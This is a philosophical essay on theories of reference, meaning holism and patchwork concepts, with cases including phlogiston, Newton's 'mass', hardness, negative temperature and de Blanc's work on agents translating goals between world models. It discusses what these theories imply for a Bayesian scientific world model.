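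A purely causal theory also has trouble with terms that refer to nothing. Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, argues that it cannot explain such cases without a descriptive element. If "phlogiston" simply named whatever causes flames, people who believed in phlogiston might have been referring to oxygen all along. Hao writes in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that critics say causal theories make reference too easy, while descriptivist theories cannot account for terms that keep referring when theories change.

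In mixed theories, a description specifies what sort of thing a term names, and causal contact determines which thing of that sort it is. "Water" might name the liquid that fills this lake, whatever its make-up. In Stathis Psillos's version, the term keeps a core description of how its referent causes the phenomena. "Phlogiston" then refers to nothing, because burning things give off nothing that plays the role the theory gave phlogiston. "Ether", the nineteenth-century term for the carrier of light waves, may have referred to the electromagnetic field.

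The core description must include enough to keep "phlogiston" from referring to oxygen, but not so much that "ether" refers to nothing. Hao adds the relevant experimental conditions to the description so that it can stay exactly true when the theory changes. Rivat, in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, keeps only terms whose referents we can specify within the range where the theory is accurate. Neither restriction obviously helps with "mass", because Newton's theory is accurate only at speeds where rest mass and relativistic mass are almost equal. Brigandt (2005), in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*, uses the biological term "homology" to argue that the causal theory is incomplete even for natural kinds, and that adding descriptions does not fully fix it.

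### Priestley's dephlogisticated air

In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned unusually brightly. He believed that a flame goes out in a closed vessel when the air can absorb no more phlogiston. He concluded that the gas had contained very little phlogiston to begin with, so he called it "dephlogisticated air". The gas was oxygen, but no air fits the description "air with phlogiston removed", because phlogiston does not exist.

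The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that the phrase "dephlogisticated air" did not always refer to the same thing. On his account, each use of a term goes back to an event that fixed what it refers to, and the set of such events is the term's reference potential. Chemists fixed the reference of "dephlogisticated air" in at least two ways, sometimes by describing it as air without phlogiston and sometimes by contact with the gas in the vessel. The phrase referred to nothing when Priestley explained his theory of combustion, but it referred to oxygen when he reported that he had breathed the gas and that his chest had felt light afterwards, and that report may well have been true. No single modern word can therefore replace the phrase throughout Priestley's writings.

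Kitcher chooses between possible referents by asking what the speaker mainly intended, assuming that the speaker's beliefs and desires relate to the world much as ours do. Ryan retells Kitcher's example of a millionairess, Eustacia Evergreen, who hires an impersonator to live among unsuspecting neighbours. A neighbour who promises to introduce a friend to the famous Eustacia is referring to the millionairess, but when the same neighbour says that Eustacia invited everyone to a party yesterday, the reference is to the impersonator. The neighbour does not notice the change in reference, and Priestley likewise need not have noticed when his own terms changed reference.

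This method risks being circular. If a modern reader decides that Priestley's term refers to oxygen in the passages where that makes him right, and to nothing in the others, the reader cannot then use the number of true passages to show how much the phlogiston chemists knew. The method is safer when the reader decides what the term refers to from something other than the truth of the sentence, such as a description of the apparatus just before it.

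Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, gives another account, which does not require "phlogiston" itself to refer. Schurz proved that, under certain conditions, the expressions responsible for an old theory's success correspond to expressions in the theory that replaced it. For example, phlogiston chemists thought that a metal ore gained phlogiston when they heated it with charcoal to get the metal, while modern chemists say that it loses oxygen. A reader can replace the whole old description with the modern one without finding a modern equivalent for "phlogiston".

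Kitcher later examined "gene", a term with far more possible referents. *Genes* (Kitcher, 1982) opens with a quoted list of more than a dozen things that biologists have taken a gene to be, including "an abstract point on a recombination map" and a segment of a chromosome.

### Partial reference

Field (1973), in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference*, argued that sometimes even the context of a single use does not settle what a term refers to. His example was Newton's "mass". Ryan sets out the argument in detail.

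Field starts from two claims that Newton accepted: momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is the same in every frame of reference. If "mass" referred to relativistic mass, only the first claim is true, and if it referred to rest mass, only the second is. Field found nothing in how Newton used the word that favoured either referent.

Field concluded that Newton's word "mass" partially referred to each quantity and fully referred to neither. The word did not lack reference altogether, since Newton could put an object on a balance and correctly state that its mass was between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms. That statement is true of either quantity because the two are equal for a body at rest. Partial reference differs from ordinary ambiguity. A person who says "bank" normally means either a riverbank or a financial institution, even if the listener can't tell which. In Field's view, there was no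 fact about which mass Newton meant in any of his uses of the word.

A sentence with such a word can still be true or false. It is true if it is true for every candidate referent, false if it is false for every candidate, and otherwise neither. Each candidate must be used consistently throughout the sentence.

| Newtonian statement | If "mass" is relativistic mass | If "mass" is rest mass | Result |
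|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | True | False | Neither |
| Mass is the same in every frame | False | True | Neither |
| Both of these claims hold | False | False | False |
| At least one of these claims holds | True | True | True |
| The mass of this object, at rest on the balance, is between 1.21 and 1.22 kg | True | True | True |

Newton's two claims are jointly false because no single quantity makes both true, although neither is false by itself. At least one of them is true, but there is no fact about which. To work out whether a combination of claims is true, we therefore have to check each candidate quantity against the whole combination, because the truth values of the separate claims are not enough.

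John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in 1977 that Newton's "mass" referred to rest mass. According to Ryan, they accepted that partial reference is possible but denied that "mass" is an example or that the word is ambiguous in modern physics. Relativity offers some support for their choice. If physicists measure a body's velocity by a clock that travels with it, its momentum is exactly rest mass times velocity. For example, a body with a rest mass of 1 kg that moves at 0.6 of the speed of light has a velocity of 0.75 of the speed of light by its own clock, and multiplying that velocity by 1 kg gives the correct momentum. Rest mass would then satisfy both of Newton's claims.

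A defender of Field can answer that this changes the reference of "velocity" to keep that of "mass" fixed. Newton assumed that all accurate clocks agree, so he had no reason to specify a clock that moves with the body, and "velocity" may also have referred only partially. Modern usage doesn't settle the matter either. Most physicists now use "mass" for rest mass, but Petkov writes in *On Relativistic Mass* that it is "exceedingly obvious that there are two masses in relativity". Even if everyone agreed with Earman and Fine about what "mass" refers to today, that would not show what it referred to when Newton used it in 1687.

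We also can't settle the question by counting how many of Newton's laws each quantity preserves. The physicist Strassler explains that relativistic mass keeps the rule for momentum but not, in general, the rule that force is mass times acceleration. If we understand force and acceleration as Newton did, rest mass doesn't keep that rule either. Earman and Fine need a reason to think that being the same for every observer, as rest mass is, mattered more to Newton's concept than the rule for momentum did. Without one, Field's description seems more accurate.

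Papineau objected in 1979 that Field's account undermines itself. Field thinks that many current scientific terms also refer only partially. If future physicists split rest mass into several quantities, even the report about the balance might turn out true for some of those quantities and false for others. Field describes a series of such splits in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Before Newton, "heavier than" was indeterminate between having more weight and having more mass, and Einstein in effect discovered that "more massive than" was indeterminate as well.

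When a new theory splits an old term into two meanings, an old statement using that term becomes indeterminate only if it is true on one meaning and false on the other. Newton's distinction between weight and mass, for example, does not affect the claim that one object is heavier than another if it has more of both. The claim does become indeterminate if the first object is on the Moon and has more mass but less weight than the second, which is on the Earth. Papineau is right that we cannot rule out such surprises for our own terms, but this does not imply that every past measurement will become indeterminate.

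### What a world model would do with an old term

Suppose a user submits the statement "A candle burns longer in dephlogisticated air than in ordinary air" and specifies Priestley's sense. The theories of reference imply different responses from the system.

| Theory | What the system would do | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's descriptivism | Look for the one thing that fits, or nearly fits, the phlogiston theory | False, if statements about nothing count as false |
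| Kuhn's incommensurability | Answer in the vocabulary of the phlogiston theory and label the answer as such | True for a phlogiston chemist, with no exact modern equivalent |
| Causal theory | Identify the gas that Priestley collected | True of oxygen |
| Mixed theory | Identify the gas, then check it against the core description | True, unless the core requires the removal of phlogiston |
| Kitcher's reference potential | Find out which event fixed the reference of this particular use | True if it was the collection of the gas |

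Kitcher's account poses a problem for semantic anchoring in the Scientist AI, whose designers expect a single representation to serve both for a statement and for the same words in people's claims. If Kitcher is right, two sentences by Priestley can contain the same phrase but need different representations. Attaching the author and date to each record would then not be enough, because the system would also have to infer from the surrounding text what the phrase refers to each time.

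Under Field's account, the system would list the candidates, evaluate the statement for each and give a firm answer only when they agree. In his later paper, he argues that when the candidates may disagree, a person's degree of belief in a statement should equal the probability that it is determinately true, meaning true for every candidate. The degrees of belief in a statement and its negation can then add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the statement is indeterminate.

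A system might be certain of relativity and give a probability of 0.9 to Field's view that Newton's "mass" partially referred to both quantities, and 0.1 to Earman and Fine's view that it referred to rest mass. "Momentum is mass times velocity", as Newton meant it, is indeterminate on Field's view and false on Earman and Fine's, so the system should believe it to degree 0 and its negation to degree 0.1. The system should believe to degree 1 that Newton's two claims are not both true, because Field, Earman and Fine would all agree on that if "velocity" keeps its ordinary sense.

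A weighted average of the readings would give a different result. If the system split the 0.9 equally between the two quantities, it would return 0.45 for the statement and 0.55 for its negation. These numbers would be reasonable if Newton had meant one of the quantities and we did not know which. On Field's view there is no fact about which one he meant, so reporting 0.45 would wrongly imply that a newly discovered manuscript might settle the question. The Scientist AI's target is an ordinary Bayesian probability, and the probabilities of a statement and its negation always add up to 1. To follow Field, the system would have to report separate numbers for the statement and its negation.

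## Does every change of belief change what words mean?

Lewis's method and the mixed theories both require separating the beliefs that define a term from beliefs that are merely about the thing it names. Meaning holists think nobody can separate the two, so any belief that involves a word may contribute to its meaning. If they are right, a world model cannot learn anything about blood pressure without changing the meaning of its statements about hypertension.

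### The argument for holism

Holists start from the idea that words get their meaning from the inferences people make with them. The philosopher David Chalmers uses "and" as an example in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*. A mental symbol means "and" if people who accept P and accept Q also accept the two joined by that symbol, and people who accept them joined also accept each one separately. The general argument runs as follows:

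1. Some of the inferences that people make with a word are part of its meaning.
2. No principled line separates those inferences from the rest.
3. So if some of the inferences count, all of them do.
4. Inferences connect each word to many others, so a change in the meaning of one word changes the meanings of all the rest.

Step 2 comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued in 1951 that observations test groups of claims, not single claims. When a prediction fails, scientists can give up the theory, their assumptions about the instruments or, in an extreme case, a law of logic. Quine concluded that people can keep any statement if they change enough others, and that no statement is immune to revision. For Quine, "Bachelors are unmarried", which seems to give the meaning of a word, does not differ in kind from "Bachelors dislike commitment", which seems to be a claim about people.

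Atomists such as Jerry Fodor reject step 1 because they think a word's meaning is just what it refers to. Molecularists such as Michael Devitt accept step 1 but reject step 3. They think only a small group of inferences gives a word its meaning, and many of them try to draw the line that step 2 rules out. Block (1998), in *Holism*, points out that step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. Similarly, no principled number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but that does not make everyone bald.

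According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), step 4 needs the further assumption that every change in how people use a word changes its meaning. But different patterns of use might produce the same meaning, just as different vote counts can elect the same candidate, so the argument fails as a proof. Holism is still hard to dismiss, because molecularists have not agreed on how to choose the inferences that matter.

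### Field's conceptual roles

In 1977 Hartry Field made the idea of an inferential role precise enough to calculate. On his definition, which Block gives in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), two sentences have the same role for a person if and only if they have the same conditional probability given every other sentence. We can apply this test to one sentence at two times to find out whether a change of belief has altered its role.

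Suppose a woman considers three sentences, "It rained last night", "The lawn is wet" and "The street is wet". She gives rain a probability of 0.5. She thinks the lawn has a 0.9 chance of being wet if it rained and a 0.1 chance if it didn't, and the same goes for the street. Once she knows whether it rained, she can learn nothing more about the lawn from the state of the street. The table compares what happens if she sees that the street is wet with what happens if she learns instead that a canopy covers the lawn, so that its chance of being wet is 0.1 whether or not it rained.

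| Probability of | At first | After she sees the wet street | After she learns of the canopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Wet lawn | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| Wet lawn, given rain | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wet lawn, given wet street | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| Rain, given wet lawn | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Seeing the street makes her much more confident that the lawn is wet, but it doesn't change either conditional probability of "The lawn is wet" in the table. Learning about the canopy changes both, although a canopy has nothing to do with what "lawn" or "wet" means.

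But Field's definition covers every sentence, including compound ones, which makes it much stricter. Suppose she has also tossed a coin and not yet looked at it. The sentence "The coin landed heads or the street is dry" has a probability of 0.75 at first, so the probability of heads given that sentence is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. After she sees that the street is wet, the compound sentence can be true only if the coin landed heads, so the probability of heads given that sentence rises to 1. The conceptual role of "The coin landed heads" has therefore changed, even though the street has no bearing on the coin.

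The same construction works for almost any sentence she is unsure about. If a sentence kept its meaning only as long as its role in Field's sense stayed the same, a single glance at a street would change the meaning of nearly everything she could say. That is a good reason to think the requirement is too strict. A weaker requirement could include only some of the conditional probabilities, but somebody would have to choose which ones.

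Block did not adopt Field's definition, partly because Bayesian reasoning starts from a given set of hypotheses and does not explain how people think of new ones. People also cannot store all the conditional probabilities that such reasoning needs. Block cites a calculation by the philosopher Gilbert Harman that thirty pieces of evidence would require about a billion of them.

### What Bayesian updating takes for granted

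Bayesians use conditional probabilities to revise beliefs. If a person learns E and nothing else, the new probability of a sentence S should equal its old probability given E:

P_new(S) = P_old(S | E)

The rule makes sense only if S expresses the same proposition, or claim about the world, on both sides, a condition that Chalmers (2011) makes explicit in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*. Holism implies that this condition almost never holds. In an example of Block's, someone accepts the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejects it, which changes what they infer from it. For a holist, the sentence's meaning has therefore changed too, and it is hard to say what the person has changed their mind about.

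The same difficulty could arise in the Scientist AI when developers add records to its dataset and compare the new answers with the old ones. Bengio and colleagues' formula uses the same variable, y, in both calculations. But semantic anchoring ties y's meaning to the whole pattern of evidence, which the new records change. If y came to stand for something slightly different, the mathematics would still work and the formula would not show the change.

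Chalmers uses the condition as a test for conceptual change. Suppose Fred says all bachelors are untidy, then meets a tidy unmarried man of 25 and says the man isn't a bachelor, because bachelors must be over 30. If, before meeting him, Fred would have given his original claim a high probability supposing such a man existed, he had an unusual concept of a bachelor all along. If he would have given it a low probability, and he is fully rational, he has changed what he means. Chalmers thinks this test provides the principled distinction that Quine said was missing.

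In *Chalmers on Analyticity and A Priority*, Heck gives a counterexample to Chalmers's test for change of meaning. If you discovered that most people and dictionaries use "bachelor" for any man who isn't in a sexually exclusive relationship, married or not, it would be reasonable to adopt that usage and reject "All bachelors are unmarried". But it is also reasonable now to give that sentence a low probability on the supposition that people use the word this way. The old conditional probability matches the new probability, so the test detects no change of meaning.

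"Planet" is a real case of this kind. In 2005, an astronomer who expected to follow the International Astronomical Union could have given "Pluto is a planet" a probability near zero on the supposition that the union would require a planet to have cleared its orbit. When the union did so, the astronomer's probability would have fallen exactly as the rule requires, even though the word had a new definition. A world model trained on text about how people adopt definitions would have similar expectations, so the test would miss many of the changes of meaning that the model had predicted.

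A mismatch between the two probabilities is not conclusive either. Chalmers's handout for *Constructing the World, Chapter 7* lists several objections, including that a rational person might reset their starting probabilities and that the sentences describing the evidence must keep their meaning. Rupert (2016), in *Embodied Knowledge, Conceptual Change, and the A Priori*, objects that Chalmers assumes our concepts determine in advance what would count as evidence for what. This objection is weaker against a Predictor, which can return a probability for any statement in any context before the evidence arrives.

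### Similar meanings, chosen inferences and fixed reference

Block and Harman suggest asking how similar two meanings are instead of whether they are the same. Two people who disagree about Bernini can then mean nearly the same thing by the sentence. Fodor and Ernest Lepore object that similarity is hard to define without assuming sameness. If we say that two people mean something similar by "cat" because both believe that cats are mammals, we assume that they mean the same thing by "mammal", since otherwise they wouldn't share that belief. Block admitted in 1998 that nobody had made specific suggestions about the respects in which meanings can be similar.

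The same problem arises in probability theory. If there is at most a 1 per cent chance that exactly one of two propositions is true, their probabilities differ by at most 0.01, and a Bayesian could often treat them as one. But to establish that figure, the Bayesian needs a model that contains both propositions with settled meanings. Two senses that are similar overall can also differ greatly in a particular case, as the narrower 1950 sense of "planet" and the present sense do for a query about Pluto.

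Another reply is that only certain inferences give a word its meaning. Lewis suggested that a term need only satisfy most of the inferences that define it. If three inferences define "if", whatever satisfies any two of them qualifies. This leaves room for disagreement about the third. But Block warns that more than one thing may then qualify, the same problem that Newton's "mass" poses for Lewis.

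In Akeel Bilgrami's view, the context determines which inferences people must share to mean the same thing by a word. People who offer each other sugar for their coffee need to agree that it is sweet, but they don't need to agree on which plants it comes from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this account works less well when people disagree, because they then differ over an inference that matters in the context.

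A user can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing which inferences fix a word's meaning, for example by specifying "planet" as the International Astronomical Union defined it in 2006. Quine's argument allows this, because people can agree on a line between changes of meaning and changes of belief even if, as he argued, there is no principled one. The words in the definition may also change in meaning.

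Block himself thinks meaning has two components, conceptual role and reference. He imagines that his trousers are on fire and that he jumps into a swimming pool because he thinks water puts out fires. His double on Putnam's Twin Earth does the same. The word "water" has the same conceptual role for both men, which explains why both jump, but it refers to H₂O for Block and XYZ for his double. The role can change as a person learns more while the reference stays the same, so the conditions under which a sentence is true also stay the same.

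This is the most useful reply for Bayesian updating, because the rule requires a sentence to keep its truth conditions but not its inferential links. But Fodor and Lepore ask why the two components must go together, and why a word couldn't have the conceptual role of "water" but refer to the number four. Block's view also helps only when a term has a stable reference, and if Field is right, Newton's "mass" did not refer to a single quantity.

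### When a world model replaces its own theory

A system that adopts a new basic theory may no longer be able to express the old proposition. De Blanc (2011) studied this problem for AI agents with goals in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Suppose programmers tell an agent to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then switches to a quantum theory in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to translate its goal into the new theory before it can act on that goal.

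De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model specifies how the agent's actions change the state and what the agent observes in each state. A utility function U assigns a value to every state of the old model. De Blanc's method constructs a map φ from the new states to the old ones, and each new state gets the value of the old state it is mapped to. The map can also spread a new state over several old ones with different probabilities. The new state's value is then the average of their values, weighted by those probabilities.

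The method searches for φ together with a map back, written φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, the prediction should nearly match the new model's own. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict the same observations. A computer searches for the pair of maps that minimises the total error, which de Blanc measures by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

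In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of the search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle cell almost equally between the old second and third cells. The agent's goal became standing at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

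The same method could carry over a statement, since a statement is also a function on states, equal to 1 where it is true and 0 where it is false. "The agent is in the second cell", in the old sense, would have the value 1 in the new second cell, 0.503 in the middle cell and 0 elsewhere. The 0.503 arises because the old vocabulary does not include the middle cell. It does not express doubt about where the agent is, since the new state specifies that exactly. A system that reported it as an ordinary probability would make the mistake that Field warns against in his account of "mass".

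De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true at the ends, but an agent that starts in the middle cell of the longer corridor returns there with a probability of only 0.28. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also requires the agent's sensors and possible actions to stay the same, but scientists often change their theories after acquiring new instruments, which would change the sensors.

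For query terms, a more basic limitation is that the method compares only the structure of the two models, not how people use words. The 2006 vote changed no prediction about how Pluto moves, so the models before and after it would have the same structure. φ would match each state with itself, and "Pluto is a planet" would keep its original reading. The method would also work poorly for terms that refer to nothing. Every new state must correspond to some old state or mixture of states, so a map from modern chemistry to the phlogiston theory would probably match charcoal with a substance rich in phlogiston. The method would then count "Charcoal contains phlogiston" as true.

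## What happens when a concept breaks up into local uses?

De Blanc's method translates a whole theory at once, but many words change more gradually, as people apply them to one unfamiliar thing after another. The philosopher Mark Wilson argued in a 1982 paper, and later in his book *Wandering Significance*, that people can extend a word to new cases in different ways, and that the word may end up with no single property that it stands for in all its correct uses.

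### The islanders and the aeroplane

Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, retells Wilson's example of an isolated island where birds are the only things that fly. The islanders have a word, "ave", and believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. Then an aeroplane arrives. If an islander first sees it in the sky, he calls it an ave, and when it lands he concludes that not all aves are alive. If he first sees it on the ground, he decides that it isn't an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that other things can fly too. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* suggests that an islander who found a wrecked plane might even take it for a house.

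"Ave" ends up meaning "flying thing" on the first route and "bird" on the second, although Edwin used it in exactly the same way on both routes until the plane came. Either way, he thinks he is using the word as he always did.

Around 1820 naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a type of zebra that lives in Kenya, and a few years later they called a different-looking type from present-day Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They then found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and that one gradually shades into the other. Jackman argues that if they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. The Kenyan animals have striped feet and the Zimbabwean ones do not, so "Grant's zebra has striped feet" is true but would have been false if the name had covered the whole species. Jackman thinks that the later usage helps to determine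 what people meant in 1820. He notes in *Temporal Externalism, Normativity and Use* that Wilson described this way of reading old sentences without endorsing it.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named the underlying condition "open texture" in 1945. A word has open texture if there could be a case where neither its established use nor the facts settle whether it applies. Shapiro and Roberts's *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019) gives "mother" as an example. People used to take for granted that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Now that doctors can transfer eggs, these can be two different women, and the old use of "mother" does not determine which of them the word applies to. Speakers can choose one of the two, let the word take on several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

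Wilson is most interested in words that take on several senses without anybody noticing. *Platforms, Patchworks, and Parking Garages* (Brandom, 2007) describes Wilson's target as the idea that each predicate, a word such as "hard" or "red", is fixed to one property. Wilson thinks people can describe a complicated world only with simplified methods that each work over a limited range. They extend a method until it stops working and then switch to another, often keeping the same word. He doesn't consider this a defect, because each method works within its range.

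Square roots show exactly how a route can matter. Complex numbers fill a plane, with the ordinary numbers along one line through it. If a number starts at 1, with 1 as its square root, and moves in a circle around zero while the root changes smoothly, the root turns through half the angle that the number does. After a full turn the number is back at 1, but its root has made only half a turn and is now −1. Both roots are correct, and the route determines which one you get. Wilson compares this to a parking garage, where a driver can go round the ramp and return to the same spot on the plan but on a different floor.

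### Hardness

Hardness is roughly a material's resistance to penetration or surface damage, and engineers test it in several ways:

- **Scratching.** The Mohs scale ranks minerals from talc, at 1, to diamond, at 10, according to which can scratch which.
- **Indentation.** In a Brinell test, a machine presses a hard ball into a metal and the tester measures the dent that remains. A durometer, used on rubbers and plastics, measures how far a spring-loaded point sinks in while it is still pressing.
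- **Rebound.** A hammer falls on the surface, and the tester reads the hardness from the height of the bounce, as Polymer Service Merseburg's *Mobile Hardness Measurement* describes.

These tests measure different properties. A Brinell dent shows how easily the material deforms permanently, while a durometer mainly shows how stiff it is. A high bounce shows that the surface returned most of the hammer's energy, either because it is hard or because it is springy. Even scratch tests don't always rank materials in a single order. The mineral kyanite has a Mohs hardness of about 5 along its crystals and nearly 7 across them, so it is softer than feldspar (6) in one direction and harder in the other.

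Each test also suits certain materials. Brandom lists squeezing or pressing for plastics and rubbers, scratching and cutting for ceramics, and striking and rubbing for metals. According to CALCE's *Material Hardness*, a standard indenter goes too deep to measure a thin coating, and its readings vary widely on non-uniform materials. Engineers can convert between some scales, but TWI's *Reliable methods of portable hardness testing* says that conversions from one portable tester used on aluminium are only approximate. Missouri S&T's *Introduction to Hardness Testing* calls "hardness" an ambiguous term when used alone.

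The ranges of the tests overlap, so an engineer could test a material of intermediate brittleness with methods designed for either brittle or malleable materials, and the choice might change its hardness rating. Brandom concludes that there may be no straightforward fact about which of two samples is harder.

### Temperature at the extremes

Temperature has remained a more unified concept than hardness, but it also needed new methods at each end of its range. Mercury boils at 357 °C, so a mercury thermometer is useless in a pottery kiln. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured kiln temperatures by how much small pieces of clay shrank. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, he put the melting point of cast iron at nearly 18,000 degrees, about eight times too high.

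The philosopher Hasok Chang proposes two tests of whether a word keeps its meaning when a new instrument extends the word's range. The old and new instruments should agree where their ranges overlap, and familiar causal assumptions, such as that heating raises the reading, should still hold. Wedgwood's figures failed the first test once other instruments could measure the same temperatures.

A stranger case arises when a system has a maximum energy. Physicists define absolute temperature T by how the entropy S changes with the energy E:

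1/T = ΔS/ΔE

Entropy increases with the number of ways a system's parts can share its energy. If four atoms can each hold either no energy or one unit, there is one arrangement with no energy in total, four with one unit, six with two, four with three and one with four. Going from one unit to two raises the number of arrangements, so T is positive, but going from two to three lowers it, so T is negative. In 1951 the physicists Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced a negative temperature in the nuclei of a lithium fluoride crystal by reversing a magnetic field faster than the nuclei could follow.

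An object at a negative temperature in kelvins is hotter than any object at a positive temperature. If the two touch and the negative one gives up some energy, the entropy of both rises, so heat flows from the negative object to the positive one. From coldest to hottest, temperatures run from just above zero through 300 kelvins to infinity, and then from minus infinity through −300 kelvins to just below zero.

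"Hotter" used to have two tests that always agreed. The hotter object had the higher temperature, and heat flowed from it to the colder one. "An object at −1 kelvin is hotter than an object at 300 kelvins" is false by the temperature test but true by the heat-flow test, which physicists follow. They can make the tests agree again by ranking objects by −1/T, which is 1 for the object at −1 kelvin and about −0.003 for the object at 300 kelvins.

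Physicists also dispute the definition itself. Jörn Dunkel and Stefan Hilbert argued in 2014 that entropy should count every arrangement with the given energy or less. For the four atoms that gives 1, 5, 11, 15 and 16, which never falls, so T is never negative. Daan Frenkel and Patrick Warren replied that a temperature defined this way no longer predicts which way heat flows. Both sides agree about how the atoms behave, so the dispute is about what purpose "temperature" must serve.

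### Patchwork concepts and the case for splitting them

Haueis (2021), in *A Generalized Patchwork Approach to Scientific Concepts*, turns Wilson's idea into a general account. A patchwork concept consists of several local uses, or patches, and the relations between them. Four things define a patch: the scale at which it applies, the technique for applying it, the domain of things it covers and the property it picks out. At the scale of ordinary engineering samples, "hardness" has at least three patches:

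| Technique | Domain | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Brinell or Rockwell indentation | Mainly metals | Resistance to permanent deformation |
| Durometer | Rubbers and plastics | Elastic stiffness |
| Wear test with dry sand | Surfaces that must withstand rubbing | Rate of wear |

Some patches are easy to join. Indenters and durometers both work on nylon, and engineers can calibrate them to give consistent values there. The wear test is harder to join, since it can match an indenter's value for a knife of one alloy but not for a knife of tool steel. All three tests share the strategy of finding a measurable form of resistance to mechanical damage and assigning numbers to it.

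The patches of "hardness" mostly cover different materials and meet at their edges, but some other words have several technical senses that apply to the same object. Brandom reports that Wilson compares "weight" to an atlas whose pages map the same ground in different ways. "Weight" can mean mass, gravitational force or the reading on a scale. An astronaut orbiting 400 kilometres up has the same mass as on the ground and is subject to nearly 90 per cent of the gravitational force, but would register nothing on a bathroom scale.

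Haueis sets three conditions for a legitimate patchwork. The techniques must give reliable results, each domain must be homogeneous, and each property must help to describe, classify or explain the behavior of the things it applies to. A test that gave different results on the same steel every day would fail the first condition, and a property that predicted nothing else about a material would fail the third.

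Critics would rather give each local use its own term, because people who share a word may argue pointlessly or switch senses mid-argument. Biologists learned this with "homology". Body parts are homologous if they come from the same part in a common ancestor, as a bat's wing and a mole's forelimb do. In the late 1960s molecular biologists began to use "sequence homology" for the degree of similarity between two genes or proteins. Someone could then argue that two proteins are 40 per cent homologous, that homologous things share an ancestor and that these two proteins therefore do. The argument is invalid because "homologous" means "similar" in the first premise and "descended from a common ancestor" in the second.

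Opponents complained about the new usage from the start, but it survived for two decades because molecular biologists had few better ways to compare molecules. In 1987 eleven scientists repeated the complaints in the journal *Cell*, and this time biologists largely abandoned the term. By then sequencing had made it practical to identify corresponding genes that had become dissimilar.

Novick and Haueis (2021), in *Conceptual Patchworks and Conceptual Housekeeping*, studied cases in which scientists decided that a patchwork concept should no longer be tolerated. They conclude that a concept's structure alone doesn't show whether it needs splitting, and that patchworks should be tolerated by default. The history of "sequence homology" supports the first conclusion, since the term's meaning hardly changed between 1967 and 1987 and only the alternatives to it improved.

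Splitting also has no obvious stopping point. In its strictest form, the physicist Percy Bridgman's operationalism implies that every measuring technique defines its own concept, which would leave scientists with too many concepts to connect their results. Engineers compromise on hardness by keeping the one word and labelling each number with its scale, so "60 HRC" means 60 on the Rockwell C scale. Having many concepts is less of a problem for a world model, which can store a separate variable for every test as long as it also learns how the results are related. That doesn't settle whether it may answer a user in a more precise term than the one the user chose.

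### Concepts that compete for evidence

A system that builds its own concepts has to decide where one ends and another begins. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) treats this as a problem of finding short descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of data x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y.

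Hu represents an agent's experience as a string I and splits it into two concepts, P₁ and P₂. The split must be a determination, meaning that any one of the three can be recovered from the other two, apart from a small logarithmic error. This keeps concepts tied to experience. The cost of a split is its excess information:

Δ = K(P₁) + K(P₂) − K(I)

If the whole record needs 10,000 bits and the two concepts need 7,000 and 3,400, the excess is 400 bits. This excess, which is low for a natural split, comes from information that both concepts contain and from anything in them that was not in the record.

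A new piece of information X goes to whichever of the two concepts gives the lower total. If each concept would contain X in full after absorbing it, Hu's comparison reduces to whether K(X | P₁) or K(X | P₂) is smaller. Suppose X is everything astronomers know about Pluto, P₁ is their records of the large planets and P₂ is their records of icy bodies beyond Neptune. If describing Pluto takes 900 bits given P₁ and 600 given P₂, moving it to the icy bodies saves 300 bits. Repeated moves of this kind make concepts grow, shrink, split or merge.

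One of Hu's results about such structures gives the number of bits needed to link two strings so that each can be recovered from the other. If getting B from A takes 40 bits and getting A from B takes 25, a single string of about 40 bits works in both directions, whereas two separate programs would take 65. The same holds for any fixed number of strings, with the number of bits set by the hardest one to recover. Hu also shows that only finitely many splits of a given record have an excess below a given limit, though there may be more than one.

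Another theorem shows that information cannot always move across a boundary, so some boundaries cannot be redrawn without adding a good deal of new information. Hu takes three large, unrelated numbers, A, C and Z, and calculates B = Z × A and D = Z + C in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number. Any two of A, B and Z give the third, as do any two of C, D and Z, so Z links A with B and C with D. Hu proves that for some choices of the numbers, no string can link A with C and B with D in the same way.

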